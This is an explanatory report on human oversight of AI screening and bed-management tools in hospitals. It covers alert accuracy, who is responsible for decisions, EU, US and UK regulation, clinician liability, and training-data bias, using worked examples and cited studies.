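# Human oversight of AI in hospital screening and bed management

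## What the tools do and where people decide

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) in screening and bed management tools. Screening tools flag people who may have or develop a condition, whether in a screening programme or among patients already in hospital. Bed management tools forecast demand for beds, predict discharges or suggest which patient should go to which bed. The tools produce scores, dates or suggestions, but what happens to the patient also depends on the staff who see this output, the protocols they work under and the settings someone chose months earlier. Human oversight means that named people control the decisions, protocols and settings, and are accountable for the outcome.

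Some 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, according to a figure cited in *The CARE Framework* (Varghese, 2026), a review of AI in hospital operations. Several of these tools can be used in one patient's care in a single day. In a hypothetical case, a 70-year-old woman arrives in the emergency department with a fever and low blood pressure. Staff enter her vital signs and blood results, and software computes her risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The score is high, so the software flags her. A doctor examines her and decides to admit her. She now needs a ward bed, and other software provides a three-day-old forecast of how full the hospital would be today, a list of ward patients likely to go home by evening, and a suggested bed for her. Until a bed is ready, she waits in the emergency department as an admitted patient, which hospitals call boarding.

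### Tools that look for illness

The sepsis software monitors people who are already patients. Every new reading can change the score, the result matters within hours, and the bedside nurse has evidence the software lacks. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Ziad Obermeyer of the University of California, Berkeley, points out that models mostly analyse the electronic record. The record leaves out how a patient walks or answers a question.

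Two years earlier, when she was well, the same woman may have had a breast screening appointment that used a different sort of screening tool. That software scores one set of X-ray images, and the radiologist can look at the same images. Nobody needs an answer within the hour, and nearly everyone who attends has no cancer.

Software that monitors inpatients may also add little to the monitoring they already get. In 2023 UC Davis Health, a hospital system in California, began testing the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing, on its bone marrow transplant unit. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, told Scientific American that the alerts were vague and that nurses caught the very sick patients much faster. The hospital dropped the device after about a year, saying the alerts offered no clear advantage over its existing monitors.

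### Tools that manage beds

A demand forecast estimates how many beds a ward or hospital will need. One method projects the pattern of past occupancy forward, including its weekly and seasonal swings. *Forecasting hospital bed occupancy* uses this method and notes that useful forecasts look years ahead for building plans and weeks or months ahead for staff rotas and holidays.

Another forecasting method starts from individual patients. *Development of a machine learning model* describes a forecast of intensive care beds after planned surgery at a large UK National Health Service trust, made by predicting each patient's need and adding up the predictions. If ten patients on a surgical list each have a 30% chance of needing intensive care, the unit should expect to need about three beds, though nobody can say for which patients, and on some days it will need five. In the three days before surgery,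 the method matched or beat the existing booking systems at two hospital sites. The total depends on calibration, meaning that about 30% of the patients given a 30% chance go on to need a bed.

A discharge prediction gives either the chance that an individual patient will go home within a day or two or the date she will leave. *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at Hartford HealthCare* describes models that predict discharges, deaths and transfers to intensive care at a group of seven US hospitals. The predictions update every morning, and more than 200 doctors, nurses and case managers use the colour-coded results in their daily patient review. The models gave a patient who had a given outcome a higher score than one who did not between 75.7% and 92.5% of the time, depending on the outcome. The finding most relevant to oversight is that combining the 48-hour discharge predictions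 with the doctors' own allowed 10% to 28.7% more discharges, with fewer readmissions. The paper also reports that the average stay fell by 0.63 days as doctors started the discharge paperwork earlier, though that figure comes from the people who built the tool.

A placement suggestion matches a waiting patient to a particular bed, so it comes closer than any other output of a bed management tool to a decision about a named person. For the woman with sepsis, the match would depend on how closely staff must monitor her, whether she needs a single room and which ward has nurses with the right skills.

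A command centre is a control room that displays these outputs together. Varghese says it differs from an ordinary dashboard because a prediction comes with a route for escalating the problem and a person assigned to follow it up. At Johns Hopkins, bed placement nurses and transport, admitting and incoming-transfer staff work through one such centre. Emergency patients there reportedly got a bed assignment 38% faster, a gain of 3.5 hours. Varghese warns that such figures do not prove cause, and that the "AI" in a command centre may be simple rules or older coordination technology. Putting these staff in one room may account for much of the gain.

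Few hospitals have a command centre. Varghese counts 68 in full operation among 6,093 US hospitals. The review's worldwide figure of roughly 300 hospitals is less reliable, because Varghese also reports that Saudi Arabia's health ministry put command centres in all 308 of that country's hospitals.

### A product on sale in 2026

GE HealthCare, a US maker of medical equipment and software, launched CareIntellect for Operations, a cloud service for hospitals sold by subscription, on 15 September 2026. It runs two models, according to Pennic's *GE HealthCare Launches CareIntellect for Operations* (2026). The Pressure Forecast model uses patient numbers, staffing, boarding times and incoming transfers to predict capacity shortages up to three days ahead. The Estimated Day of Discharge model predicts when each patient will leave, and updates its prediction every hour as test results, notes and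 orders reach the chart. The application then recommends actions, in order of priority, to staff such as charge nurses, who run the shift on a ward.

GE HealthCare's *Leveraging AI to predict hospital chaos before it happens* explains how the models work, but it was written in 2025, when both were still research and not for sale, so the finished product may differ in detail. The pressure model scores each factor, such as imaging delays or staffing, from 1 to 100, with higher scores meaning more strain. Each hospital can choose the weights used to combine these scores into one figure for a department or the whole site. Certain critical measures can also trigger an immediate alert when they pass a limit the hospital has set.

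A hospital would want both a combined score and separate limits because the combined score can hide a serious problem. Suppose five factors stand at 30 and boarding stands at 95. With equal weights, the combined score is about 41, which looks low even though the emergency department is in serious trouble. Only the separate limit on boarding would trigger an alert. The people who set the weights and limits therefore decide in advance what the hospital will treat as a problem.

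GE HealthCare's evidence of benefit for CareIntellect for Operations comes from an older product, Command Center. In an October 2025 release, the company credited Command Center with helping The Queen's Health Systems in Hawaii cut the length of emergency department stays by 41.2% and save an estimated $20 million in a year. Queen's had also opened a new operations centre at the time, so the software's share of these gains is hard to isolate. Footnotes on the CareIntellect for Operations web page attribute its outcome figures to a previous version of Command Center, and the Greek news site ot.gr makes the same point about the figures in the launch announcement. Queen's and Duke Health, in North Carolina, are the first to install CareIntellect for Operations, so it had no track record of its own at launch.

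### Who acts on the output

The same output can reach a patient under three arrangements of control.

- **Human in the loop:** a person must accept, change or reject an AI output before it affects a patient. A bed manager who sees a suggested bed for the woman with sepsis, and either confirms it or picks another, works this way. Picking another is an override, a recorded human decision that departs from the tool's output.
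- **Supervised operation:** the output takes effect unless a person steps in. Software might reorder the queue for beds every few minutes while the bed manager watches and can reverse any change.
- **Autonomous operation:** the tool acts alone, and people learn what it did afterwards, if they look.

Hospital software already ranges from simple risk scores to systems meant to adjust a patient's oxygen flow or reorder an emergency queue with little human input, according to Scientific American. A pilot project in Utah uses a chatbot to renew prescriptions, although physician associations have objected to the loss of human oversight.

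Even when a hospital keeps a human in the loop on paper, staff on the ward can end up treating an alert as an order. Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, told the magazine about an elderly woman who arrived with dangerously low blood pressure and set off a sepsis flag. The charge nurse, following protocol, told him to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, which meant her kidneys were failing and the fluid could end up in her lungs. He said so, but the charge nurse repeated the instruction because of the alert, and Hart refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

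The software in this case only raised a flag, which may have been correct, since a patient with failing kidneys can also have sepsis. The problem was a protocol that required the nurse to act on the flag. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it should be rejected, may also have contributed, but even an attentive nurse can't use her judgment if she must follow every flag.

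The number of predictions also limits what people can review. A hospital that predicts discharge every hour for 400 inpatients generates 9,600 predictions a day, and nobody will approve them one by one. People have to decide on the actions that follow, such as booking transport home or promising the bed to another patient. Oversight is even harder for patients the screening tool does not flag, because staff have no alert to accept or reject.

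### How often a flag is right

In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 patients have the condition. The tool flags 80% of the patients who have it (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity). It therefore misses 10 patients who have the condition and wrongly flags 95 who don't.

| | Have the condition | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
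| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Staff receive 135 flags, of which 40 are right. That share, about 30%, is the positive predictive value: the share of flagged people who have the condition. Many people expect a tool with "90% specificity" to be right nine times in ten when it raises a flag, and here it is wrong seven times in ten. The reason is that the 950 people without the condition so outnumber the 50 who have it that a small error rate among them yields more flags than a high success rate among the ill. In general,

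$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of people who have the condition, here 0.05.

The positive predictive value changes a great deal with $p$. Suppose the same tool examines 1,000 apparently well people, 5 of whom have the condition. It flags 4 of them and about 100 others, so only about 4% of its flags are right. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a positive predictive value measured in one group of patients will hold in another, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Those may also change because of drift, which is a change in patients, equipment, recording or practice that can make a tool less accurate than when it was tested.

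The tool flags patients whose scores are above a set threshold. If the hospital in the first example raises the threshold, sensitivity falls to 60% and specificity rises to 96%. The tool now flags 30 people who have the condition and 38 who do not. Staff have half as many flags to check, and 44% of them are right, but the tool misses 20 ill patients instead of 10. No threshold removes both kinds of error. The choice depends on how much harm a miss does and how many checks the staff can manage, which are clinical and managerial questions.

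The checks take time. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that he estimates about half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false. That is one nurse's impression, and a positive predictive value of 50% would be much higher than the invented tool's. Even so, hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which he says pulls nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk.

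### Screening errors and bed errors

If the sepsis software and the staff both miss an infection, the harm falls on one identifiable patient. Her record shows her readings and when staff finally started treatment, and she or her family can ask what went wrong. A false alarm also affects an identifiable patient, because it can lead to an unnecessary test or, in Hart's case, an order for fluids that the patient might not have tolerated.

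Bed errors are different because two patients cannot have the same bed. Suppose a placement tool suggests the last monitored bed for a man with chest pain, the bed manager confirms it, and a woman with sepsis waits nine more hours in the emergency department. His record shows a prompt admission, and hers shows only a long wait on a day when many people waited. She may never learn that she might have had the bed, and the bed manager may not know either if the screen showed only a sensible suggestion for the man.

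It is harder to judge whether a bed management tool was right than whether a screening tool was. Doctors can usually establish eventually whether a patient had sepsis, but nobody can observe how a patient would have fared in a different bed. Discharge predictions can be compared with what happened, but staff act on them, so a patient may leave on the predicted day because the prediction prompted someone to start the paperwork. Acting on a forecast of overcrowding has the opposite effect, because a good forecast looks like a false alarm if managers open extra beds and the overcrowding never comes.

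The patient who loses out from a bed-management decision may be at another hospital. Before Queen's installed Command Center, it had to turn down about half of the transfers other hospitals requested, according to Fierce Healthcare's *HLTH25*. Delays in moving patients through the hospital caused those refusals, not a faulty prediction. But a forecast that overstated the next day's demand for beds could lead a hospital to refuse a transfer it had room for, and only another hospital would have a record of what happened to that patient.

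## Assigning responsibility before the tool is used

When Adam Hart refused to give fluids to the patient with the dialysis catheter, nobody had decided beforehand whether the charge nurse's protocol or Hart's evidence should prevail. A hospital can decide this before it starts using a tool. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) advises hospital leaders to define who selects, reviews and monitors each AI tool, and to train clinicians in when to rely on it, when to question it and how to intervene. In practice, this consists of five tasks.

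1. List every decision the tool informs. A sepsis flag bears on how soon someone examines the patient, whether she gets antibiotics, whether she gets fluids and whether she moves to intensive care. It also bears on unflagged patients if staff start to check them less often. The list should include the choices made months earlier, such as the threshold and the protocol that follows a flag.
2. Name the person who makes each decision. "The sepsis team" is not a name. For decisions that arise at any hour, the name comes from the rota, with a deputy.
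3. Give that person written authority to refuse the output without asking permission, and say what happens when two people disagree. In Hart's case the rule might have been that any nurse who sees a reason to withhold fluids holds them and calls a doctor at once, while the rest of the sepsis protocol goes ahead.
4. Provide the time and training to use that authority. If the 135 flags in the earlier invented example arrive over a week and each check takes ten minutes, the checks take 22.5 hours, or more than three hours a day. The hospital has to find those hours, or raise the threshold and accept more missed patients.
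5. Settle what staff record. A usable entry holds the output, the time, the software version and threshold, the decision, and the reason in a few words.

AHRQ uses aviation to argue for training. Autopilots changed pilots' main job from flying to monitoring, and at first pilots missed warnings, trusted the system too much and lost manual skill. Redesign and training reduced those errors. Practice cases in which the tool is wrong would probably be useful for hospital staff, because those who have only seen it succeed have never practiced overriding it.

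Many hospitals would naturally require clinicians to record a reason only when they override the tool. This makes accepting the output quicker than overriding it, and leaves a record only of why people disagreed. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* (Madeira, Águas and colleagues, 2026) recommends that institutions require reasons both when clinicians follow a high-stakes output and when they override it. The paper is about psychiatry, but the point also holds for sepsis. For discharge predictions, staff should record their reasons only when they act on one, for example by assigning the bed to another patient.

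### A completed responsibility table

The table below is for an invented hospital. Permanent posts carry a person's name and shift posts carry a rota.

| Who | Sepsis alert | Bed suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier (named safety contact) | Tells the hospital which patients the tool suits and how often it errs; gives notice before changing the model; investigates reported faults | Discloses the factors and weights behind a suggestion; gives notice of changes; investigates reported faults |
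| Hospital board (Maria Lund, medical director) | Approves the purchase, the threshold and the staff hours for checking alerts; answers for the protocol | Approves the rules for who comes first when two patients need one bed; answers for those rules |
| Clinical safety lead (Dr Amir Shah) | Keeps the list of hazards; signs off the protocol; reviews missed cases and overrides every month | Keeps the list of hazards; reviews long waits, including those of patients the tool did not favour |
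| Clinician (emergency doctor in charge, by rota; bedside nurse) | Doctor examines the patient, decides on treatment and records why; nurse may hold any order that looks unsafe and call the doctor | Doctor states what the patient needs, such as monitoring or a single room; either may object to a bed |
| Bed manager (by rota) | Has no say over treatment; finds a monitored bed when the doctor asks for one | Sees everyone waiting for that bed, then accepts, changes or rejects the suggestion and records why |

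Two cells in the table are easy to leave blank. One is the board's role in the bed suggestion. If the supplier's default weights determine whether a man with chest pain gets a bed before a woman with sepsis, the supplier has set the hospital's priorities and nobody inside the hospital has approved them. The other is the bed manager's view of everyone else waiting for the same bed. The table should also show who may switch the tool off.

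An inspector can check a table like this quickly by picking an alert from a night shift last month and finding out who held each role, whether they knew they held it, and whether they had ever refused an output. If they didn't know, the table did not assign responsibility in practice.

### The EU's AI Act

In the European Union, the AI Act makes much of this a legal duty for high-risk tools. It divides the duties between the supplier (the "provider") and the hospital (the "deployer"). Article 14 requires the supplier to design the tool so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 13 covers the information the supplier must give the hospital.

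When a hospital uses a tool, Article 26 requires it to follow the supplier's instructions, make sure that the input data it controls suit the tool's purpose, monitor the tool, report serious incidents, and keep the automatic logs for at least six months. In *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) highlight Article 26(2), which requires overseers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A hospital that has done the third and fourth tasks above has most of what it needs to show this. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The guide also cites an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

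They have longer to prepare than they expected. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* records that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk duties were due to apply. The new date depends on why a tool is high-risk, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes:

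- The tool is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and needs an independent assessment before sale. Many medical devices do, and software that reads mammograms or warns of sepsis will usually take this route. The duties apply from 2 August 2028.
- The tool has a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The duties apply from 2 December 2027.

Both dates are fixed. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns against planning on another extension, because lawmakers chose not to tie the dates to the publication of technical standards. A tool already on the market before its date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a hospital could use a 2027 sepsis model for years without those rules applying to it. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030, according to the Future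 of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). This exception may cover public hospitals. Guides written before the amendment, including the one by Dennstädt and colleagues, still give August 2026, and any hospital policy that copied this date needs correcting.

Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) explains that machinery makers won an exemption from parallel compliance in the summer but device makers did not. The supplier of a sepsis tool must therefore comply with both the AI Act and device law. This may change again. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that the Commission had already proposed in December 2025 to make device law the main framework, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent.

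On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's public health committee backed removing duplicate requirements. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, a Romanian news report, adds that the committee still wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, objected the same day that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members sell such checks, though that doesn't make the objection wrong. The committee's vote doesn't change hospitals' duties yet. Since even the committee wants to keep human oversight, a hospital that prepares for Article 26 is unlikely to waste the effort.

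### Whether a bed tool is high-risk

A bed management tool is usually not a medical device, so its classification depends on whether it falls under Annex III. The relevant entry, point 5(d), covers emergency calls, the dispatch of emergency services and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The entry is clumsily drafted, and the Commission's guidelines at one point wrongly refer to the "dispatching" of triage systems. The law firm Osborne Clarke takes the entry to cover systems that triage emergency patients, and the Commission's examples support that interpretation.

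The European Commission classes a system that prioritises patients in an emergency department as high-risk under point 5(d), even if it makes no clinical assessment. It excludes from that point a system that estimates healing time for room and bed management. Occupancy forecasts and discharge predictions resemble the healing-time system, so they are probably not high-risk under point 5(d) either.

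A tool that suggests bed placements could count as either bed management or triage. If staff have already decided that the woman with sepsis is next, and the tool only finds her a bed with the right monitoring and nursing skills, that looks like bed management. If the tool instead chooses between her and the man with chest pain for the last monitored bed, it is ranking emergency patients, which a regulator could reasonably call triage. The draft guidelines have no example that settles this, and the final version may differ.

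A supplier can't avoid high-risk classification by adding a bed manager who confirms each suggestion. In the Commission's view, human involvement doesn't affect whether a use is listed in Annex III, because the Act requires high-risk systems to have human oversight. Splitting the software into modules doesn't help either, since the Commission would assess modules that jointly influence a decision as one system. A discharge predictor that feeds a ranking of emergency patients would then have the same classification as the ranking.

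An exemption covers narrow or preparatory tasks. The Commission's example is a display that shows first responders casualties' locations and body temperatures without evaluating the information to set priorities. A screen that lists waiting patients and their vital signs might qualify for the same reason. A tool that scores each patient's risk probably would not, because the exemption excludes profiling, and automated evaluation of a person's health can count as profiling.

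A tool's classification depends on the purpose its supplier intended, but hospitals sometimes use tools for other purposes. If a hospital starts using a discharge predictor to rank emergency patients, Article 25 can make the hospital the provider, with the supplier's duties as well as its own. The safest course is to get the intended purpose in writing and put it at the top of the responsibility table.

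### The United States

In US law, by contrast, the question is whether the software is a medical device. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it revised in January 2026. To qualify, software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information, such as the patient's record or clinical guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decision about care. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

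The FDA expects the supplier to meet the last condition by explaining in plain language the tool's purpose, the patients it suits, the data it uses, how it reaches a recommendation and how well it performed in testing. The professional should also see which facts about the patient led to the result and which were missing. The FDA relaxed one part of the policy in the 2026 revision and now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions.

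Mammogram software fails the first condition because it analyses images. A sepsis alert usually has trouble meeting the last, because the FDA does not extend the exemption to software for time-critical decisions, in which a clinician has little chance to check the reasoning. In April 2024 the agency authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by the US company Prenosis, as a medical device.

Most bed management tools fall outside device law because Congress also excluded software for hospital administrative support. A placement tool that predicts which patient will deteriorate comes closer to clinical advice, and its supplier should be able to explain why it is not a device. In each case, the FDA assesses the product, while the hospital decides how much time the night doctor has to review the basis of an alert.

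### The United Kingdom

England has the rules closest to the responsibility table. Two clinical safety standards cover health IT, DCB0129 for the manufacturer and DCB0160 for the organisation that deploys the system. Each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management, who corresponds to the clinical safety lead in the table. Each must also keep a hazard log that lists what could go wrong, how likely and how severe the harm would be, and what reduces the risk. Finally, each must write a safety case explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

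The hospital can't rely on the supplier's safety case alone, because many hazards arise locally. For example, a supplier can record that its alert may fire wrongly in patients on dialysis, but only the hospital knows that its protocol tells nurses to give fluids whenever the alert fires. The standards also apply whether or not a product is a medical device, so they can cover a bed management tool that device law doesn't.

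The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK's data-protection rules on automated decisions, with effect from February 2026. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, that person can obtain information about it, make representations, contest it and have a human intervene. Decisions that use health data generally need explicit consent or a basis in law with a substantial public interest.

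Confirming a suggestion with a click may not count as meaningful review. The reviewer must consider the case and have the authority and competence to change the outcome. A bed manager who approves 60 suggestions in ten minutes has an average of ten seconds for each, which a hospital would struggle to call meaningful. The rules apply only if a bed assignment is significant enough. Choosing between two equivalent wards surely isn't significant enough, but leaving an ill patient in the emergency department overnight might be.

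UK rules for medical AI are also due to change. In September 2026, the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI regulation in healthcare, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026). These include staged authorisation and closer monitoring after a product reaches the market. The Royal College of Physicians had called in January for regulation that goes beyond technical standards to address clinical accountability, meaning who answers for a decision that an AI tool informed (*RCP view on digital and AI*, 2026).

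### Who answers for harm

A hospital can comply with every rule above and still face a claim when a patient comes to harm. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) separates legal liability, professional accountability and institutional governance from the regulatory oversight described so far. Suppose that Hart had given the fluids and the patient had died. His licensing board would assess his professional accountability by asking whether he acted as a competent nurse should. A court would decide legal liability, meaning whether anyone owed the family compensation. Institutional governance would involve finding out why the hospital's protocol required fluids without an exception for kidney failure, and fixing it. The board might clear Hart even if the hospital had to pay damages.

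Agyei uses the term "accountability vacuum" for cases in which nobody has clearly taken responsibility for designing, validating, monitoring or correcting a clinical tool. The law may well apply in such cases, but nobody was doing the work.

In Europe, the route to compensation depends on what went wrong. Madeira and colleagues explain that the revised Product Liability Directive makes suppliers of defective software liable without proof of fault. Courts may presume a defect if a supplier withholds relevant evidence, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It doesn't cover harm from a sound tool that a hospital used badly, for example without training or an escalation route. The Commission proposed a second directive to make fault-based claims easier, but listed it for withdrawal in 2025, so those claims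 still depend on each country's negligence law.

### The argument over liability sinks

*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024), by Tom Lawton, Phillip Morgan, Zoe Porter and colleagues, is the best-known warning about who will end up with the blame. The title compares clinicians to heat sinks, which draw heat away from components that would otherwise burn out. In the usual arrangement, they argue, the tool recommends, the clinician approves, and the clinician is held liable because they made the decision. The clinician's job shrinks to a sense check on the tool, but they remain liable for the outcome without understanding how the tool reached its recommendation or having practical control over it.

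The argument depends on what the clinician could have seen. Hart could see a catheter, but he could not have seen that the laboratory had changed its units for a blood test or that a software update had shifted the scores. If such a fault had kept the score low and he had continued routine observations, a signed record would show that a nurse had accepted a falsely reassuring score, but very little about the fault.

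Fear of blame can also change decisions before anyone sues. Madeira and colleagues point out that clinicians may feel equally exposed whether they depart from a tool their institution has endorsed or follow it and harm results. They cite an Italian survey of 254 psychiatrists in which most reported practising defensively. That survey did not concern AI, so it supports only the general point that fear of blame can change clinical decisions.

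The usual reply is that a final human decision protects patients. The person at the bedside can notice what the software misses, as Hart did. A clinician who knows she will answer for the decision also has a reason to check the output. If the supplier took all the responsibility, she would risk nothing by approving the output, and the check might become a formality. Dennstädt and colleagues treat clinical judgment as the primary safeguard for patients, and few hospitals would want a sepsis protocol without it.

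The reply is sound mainly for errors that a clinician can see. In *Beyond Automation*, Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) argue that meaningful oversight requires competence and independent judgment, not just a person's presence. Experiments also show that reviewers miss errors even in images they can inspect. The human check is therefore worth keeping, but it is a poor reason for putting all the liability on the person who performs it.

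Madeira and colleagues propose dividing responsibility according to who controlled a fault and could have prevented it. The supplier would be responsible for the shifted scores, the hospital for the protocol without an exception, and the clinician for ignoring a visible catheter. This is not settled law, but a hospital can adopt much of it by contract. It can require the supplier to cover claims that arise from software faults, and confirm in writing that it will support staff who followed or overrode an output for a recorded reason. I expect the written confirmation to matter more on a night shift, because nurses are unlikely to have read the supply contract.

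### How mock jurors judge radiologists

Experiments with mock jurors give some idea of how ordinary people assign blame. In an early experiment, published in 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave about 2,000 US adults a scenario in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on a drug dose and the patient came to harm. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for giving standard care, and also for following the advice. Doctors who rejected nonstandard advice in order to give standard care were not judged more favourably for doing so.

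In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein, Brian Sheppard and colleagues randomly assigned 1,334 US adults to versions of a malpractice case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed or lung cancer on a scan and the patient sued. In some versions, the radiologist had used no AI. In others, the AI had also found nothing, or it had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist had disagreed. Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

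| Share siding with the patient | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI used | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI flagged it, radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

When the radiologist disagreed with a correct AI, the share of people siding with the patient was 16.6 percentage points higher for the bleed and 13.5 points higher for the cancer than when no AI was used. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, the share was only slightly lower than with no AI, and neither difference was statistically significant. The tool therefore adds to radiologists' legal risk if they wrongly overrule it, without protecting them much if they share its mistake.

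Some participants also learned how often the tool made mistakes, which made them more lenient towards the radiologist, most clearly in the brain-bleed case. A flag seems like strong evidence against the radiologist if jurors don't know that most flags are false.

In a later experiment, the same group varied when the radiologist saw the AI result. About 75% of mock jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI result already available, compared with about 53% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. The scan and the missed finding were the same in both versions.

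The participants read short written cases online, without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. In many countries, a judge would decide such a case alone. All the radiology cases involved a missed diagnosis, so they can't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false flag from the AI and sent a healthy person for a biopsy.

The incentive they point to is still a worry, because the easiest way to avoid disagreeing with the AI is to act on every flag. In the earlier example of 1,000 apparently well people, that would mean further tests for about 100 people without the condition to find 4 who have it. A hospital can weaken the incentive by recording the tool's measured error rate alongside each flag. Where time allows, it can also record the radiologist's own reading before the AI result appears. Both records have to exist before any lawsuit, so they belong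 in the responsibility table from the first day.

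## Checking the data behind the tool

The error rate recorded beside a flag can come from the supplier's report of how the tool performed elsewhere or from the hospital's test on its own patients. A hospital needs both, because the supplier knows what data the tool was trained on, and only a local test shows whether what the tool learned applies to the hospital's patients.

### What to ask the supplier

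A hospital should have written answers to five questions before it signs a contract.

1. Who was in the training data? The answer should name the type of hospital, the years, and the number of patients by age, sex, ethnicity and main illnesses. A sepsis model trained at large teaching hospitals may do worse in a small rural one that transfers its sickest patients.
2. What outcome did the model learn to predict? "Sepsis" can mean a billing code, a doctor's diagnosis or a set of measurements, and these pick out different patients.
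3. Which inputs does it need, and what happens when one is missing? If nobody has ordered a blood test, some models fill in a normal value, which makes an unexamined patient look well.
4. How did it perform in each group of patients? The answer should give the number of cases as well as the percentage, since "90% sensitivity" in a group with ten cases means nine patients.
5. Whom did the developers exclude? If they dropped everyone on dialysis, their results say nothing about a patient like the one Adam Hart treated.

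None of these answers requires the supplier to reveal its code, so trade secrecy is a weak reason for refusing them.

NSW Health's *AI system implementation issues and risk mitigation*, an evidence summary from the Australian state of New South Wales, finds that most medical AI models so far have been built on small, poor or unrepresentative datasets, often from one institution. Most also have not been validated on outside data. The summary recommends that suppliers report whose data may be missing, though it notes that many of its recommendations are expert opinion that no hospital has tried.

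### How a wrong outcome harmed Black patients

The second question is the easiest to skip, because the supplier's accuracy figures can look excellent even when the tool predicts a badly chosen outcome. The standard example is software that US health systems used to find patients for extra help, such as more contact with nurses and easier access to appointments. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), using the records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one large academic hospital.

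The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. The hospital automatically considered patients in the top 3% for the programme. Cost seemed a fair stand-in for need, since sick people generally use more care. The software did not use race as an input, and it predicted cost about equally well for both groups.

Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to care. A model that predicts cost correctly therefore gives Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients. At the cut-off for automatic consideration, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this gap would raise the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also worked with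 the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with illness in each group. Testing the predictions against cost would not have exposed it. A hospital can check any tool the same way by writing down what it wants to know and what the model predicts, then looking for patients for whom the two differ.

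Discharge predictions can have the same error. A hospital may want to know when a patient will be well enough to leave, but the record shows only when she left. If some patients have waited days for an interpreter or a care-home place, a model trained on departure dates will predict later discharges for patients with the same needs. Staff who use those predictions to decide whose paperwork to start first would then leave these patients until last, and the delays would continue.

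### What suppliers have to disclose

No single set of rules guarantees all five answers. The four main schemes differ in who must provide the information and whether anyone can enforce that requirement.

| Scheme | Who provides the information | Legal force | Results by patient group |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Supplier of a high-risk tool, to the hospital | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the tool | When "appropriate" |
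| US source attributes | Supplier of certified health record software, to its users | Binding until 28 December 2026 | Included, as measures of fairness |
| STANDING Together | People who compile datasets or build tools from them | None | Central to the recommendations |
| UK algorithmic transparency records | Public body using the tool, to the public | Mandatory for central government and some national bodies | At the public body's discretion |

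Article 13 requires instructions that state the tool's purpose, its tested accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm, and how to interpret the output. The supplier must add results for particular groups, input specifications and details of the training data only where appropriate. Article 10 requires training data that are sufficiently representative of the people the tool is for, but the supplier puts the detailed evidence for this in a technical file for regulators. A supplier could therefore comply with Article 13 without giving the hospital an answer to the fourth question, so the contract should explicitly require one.

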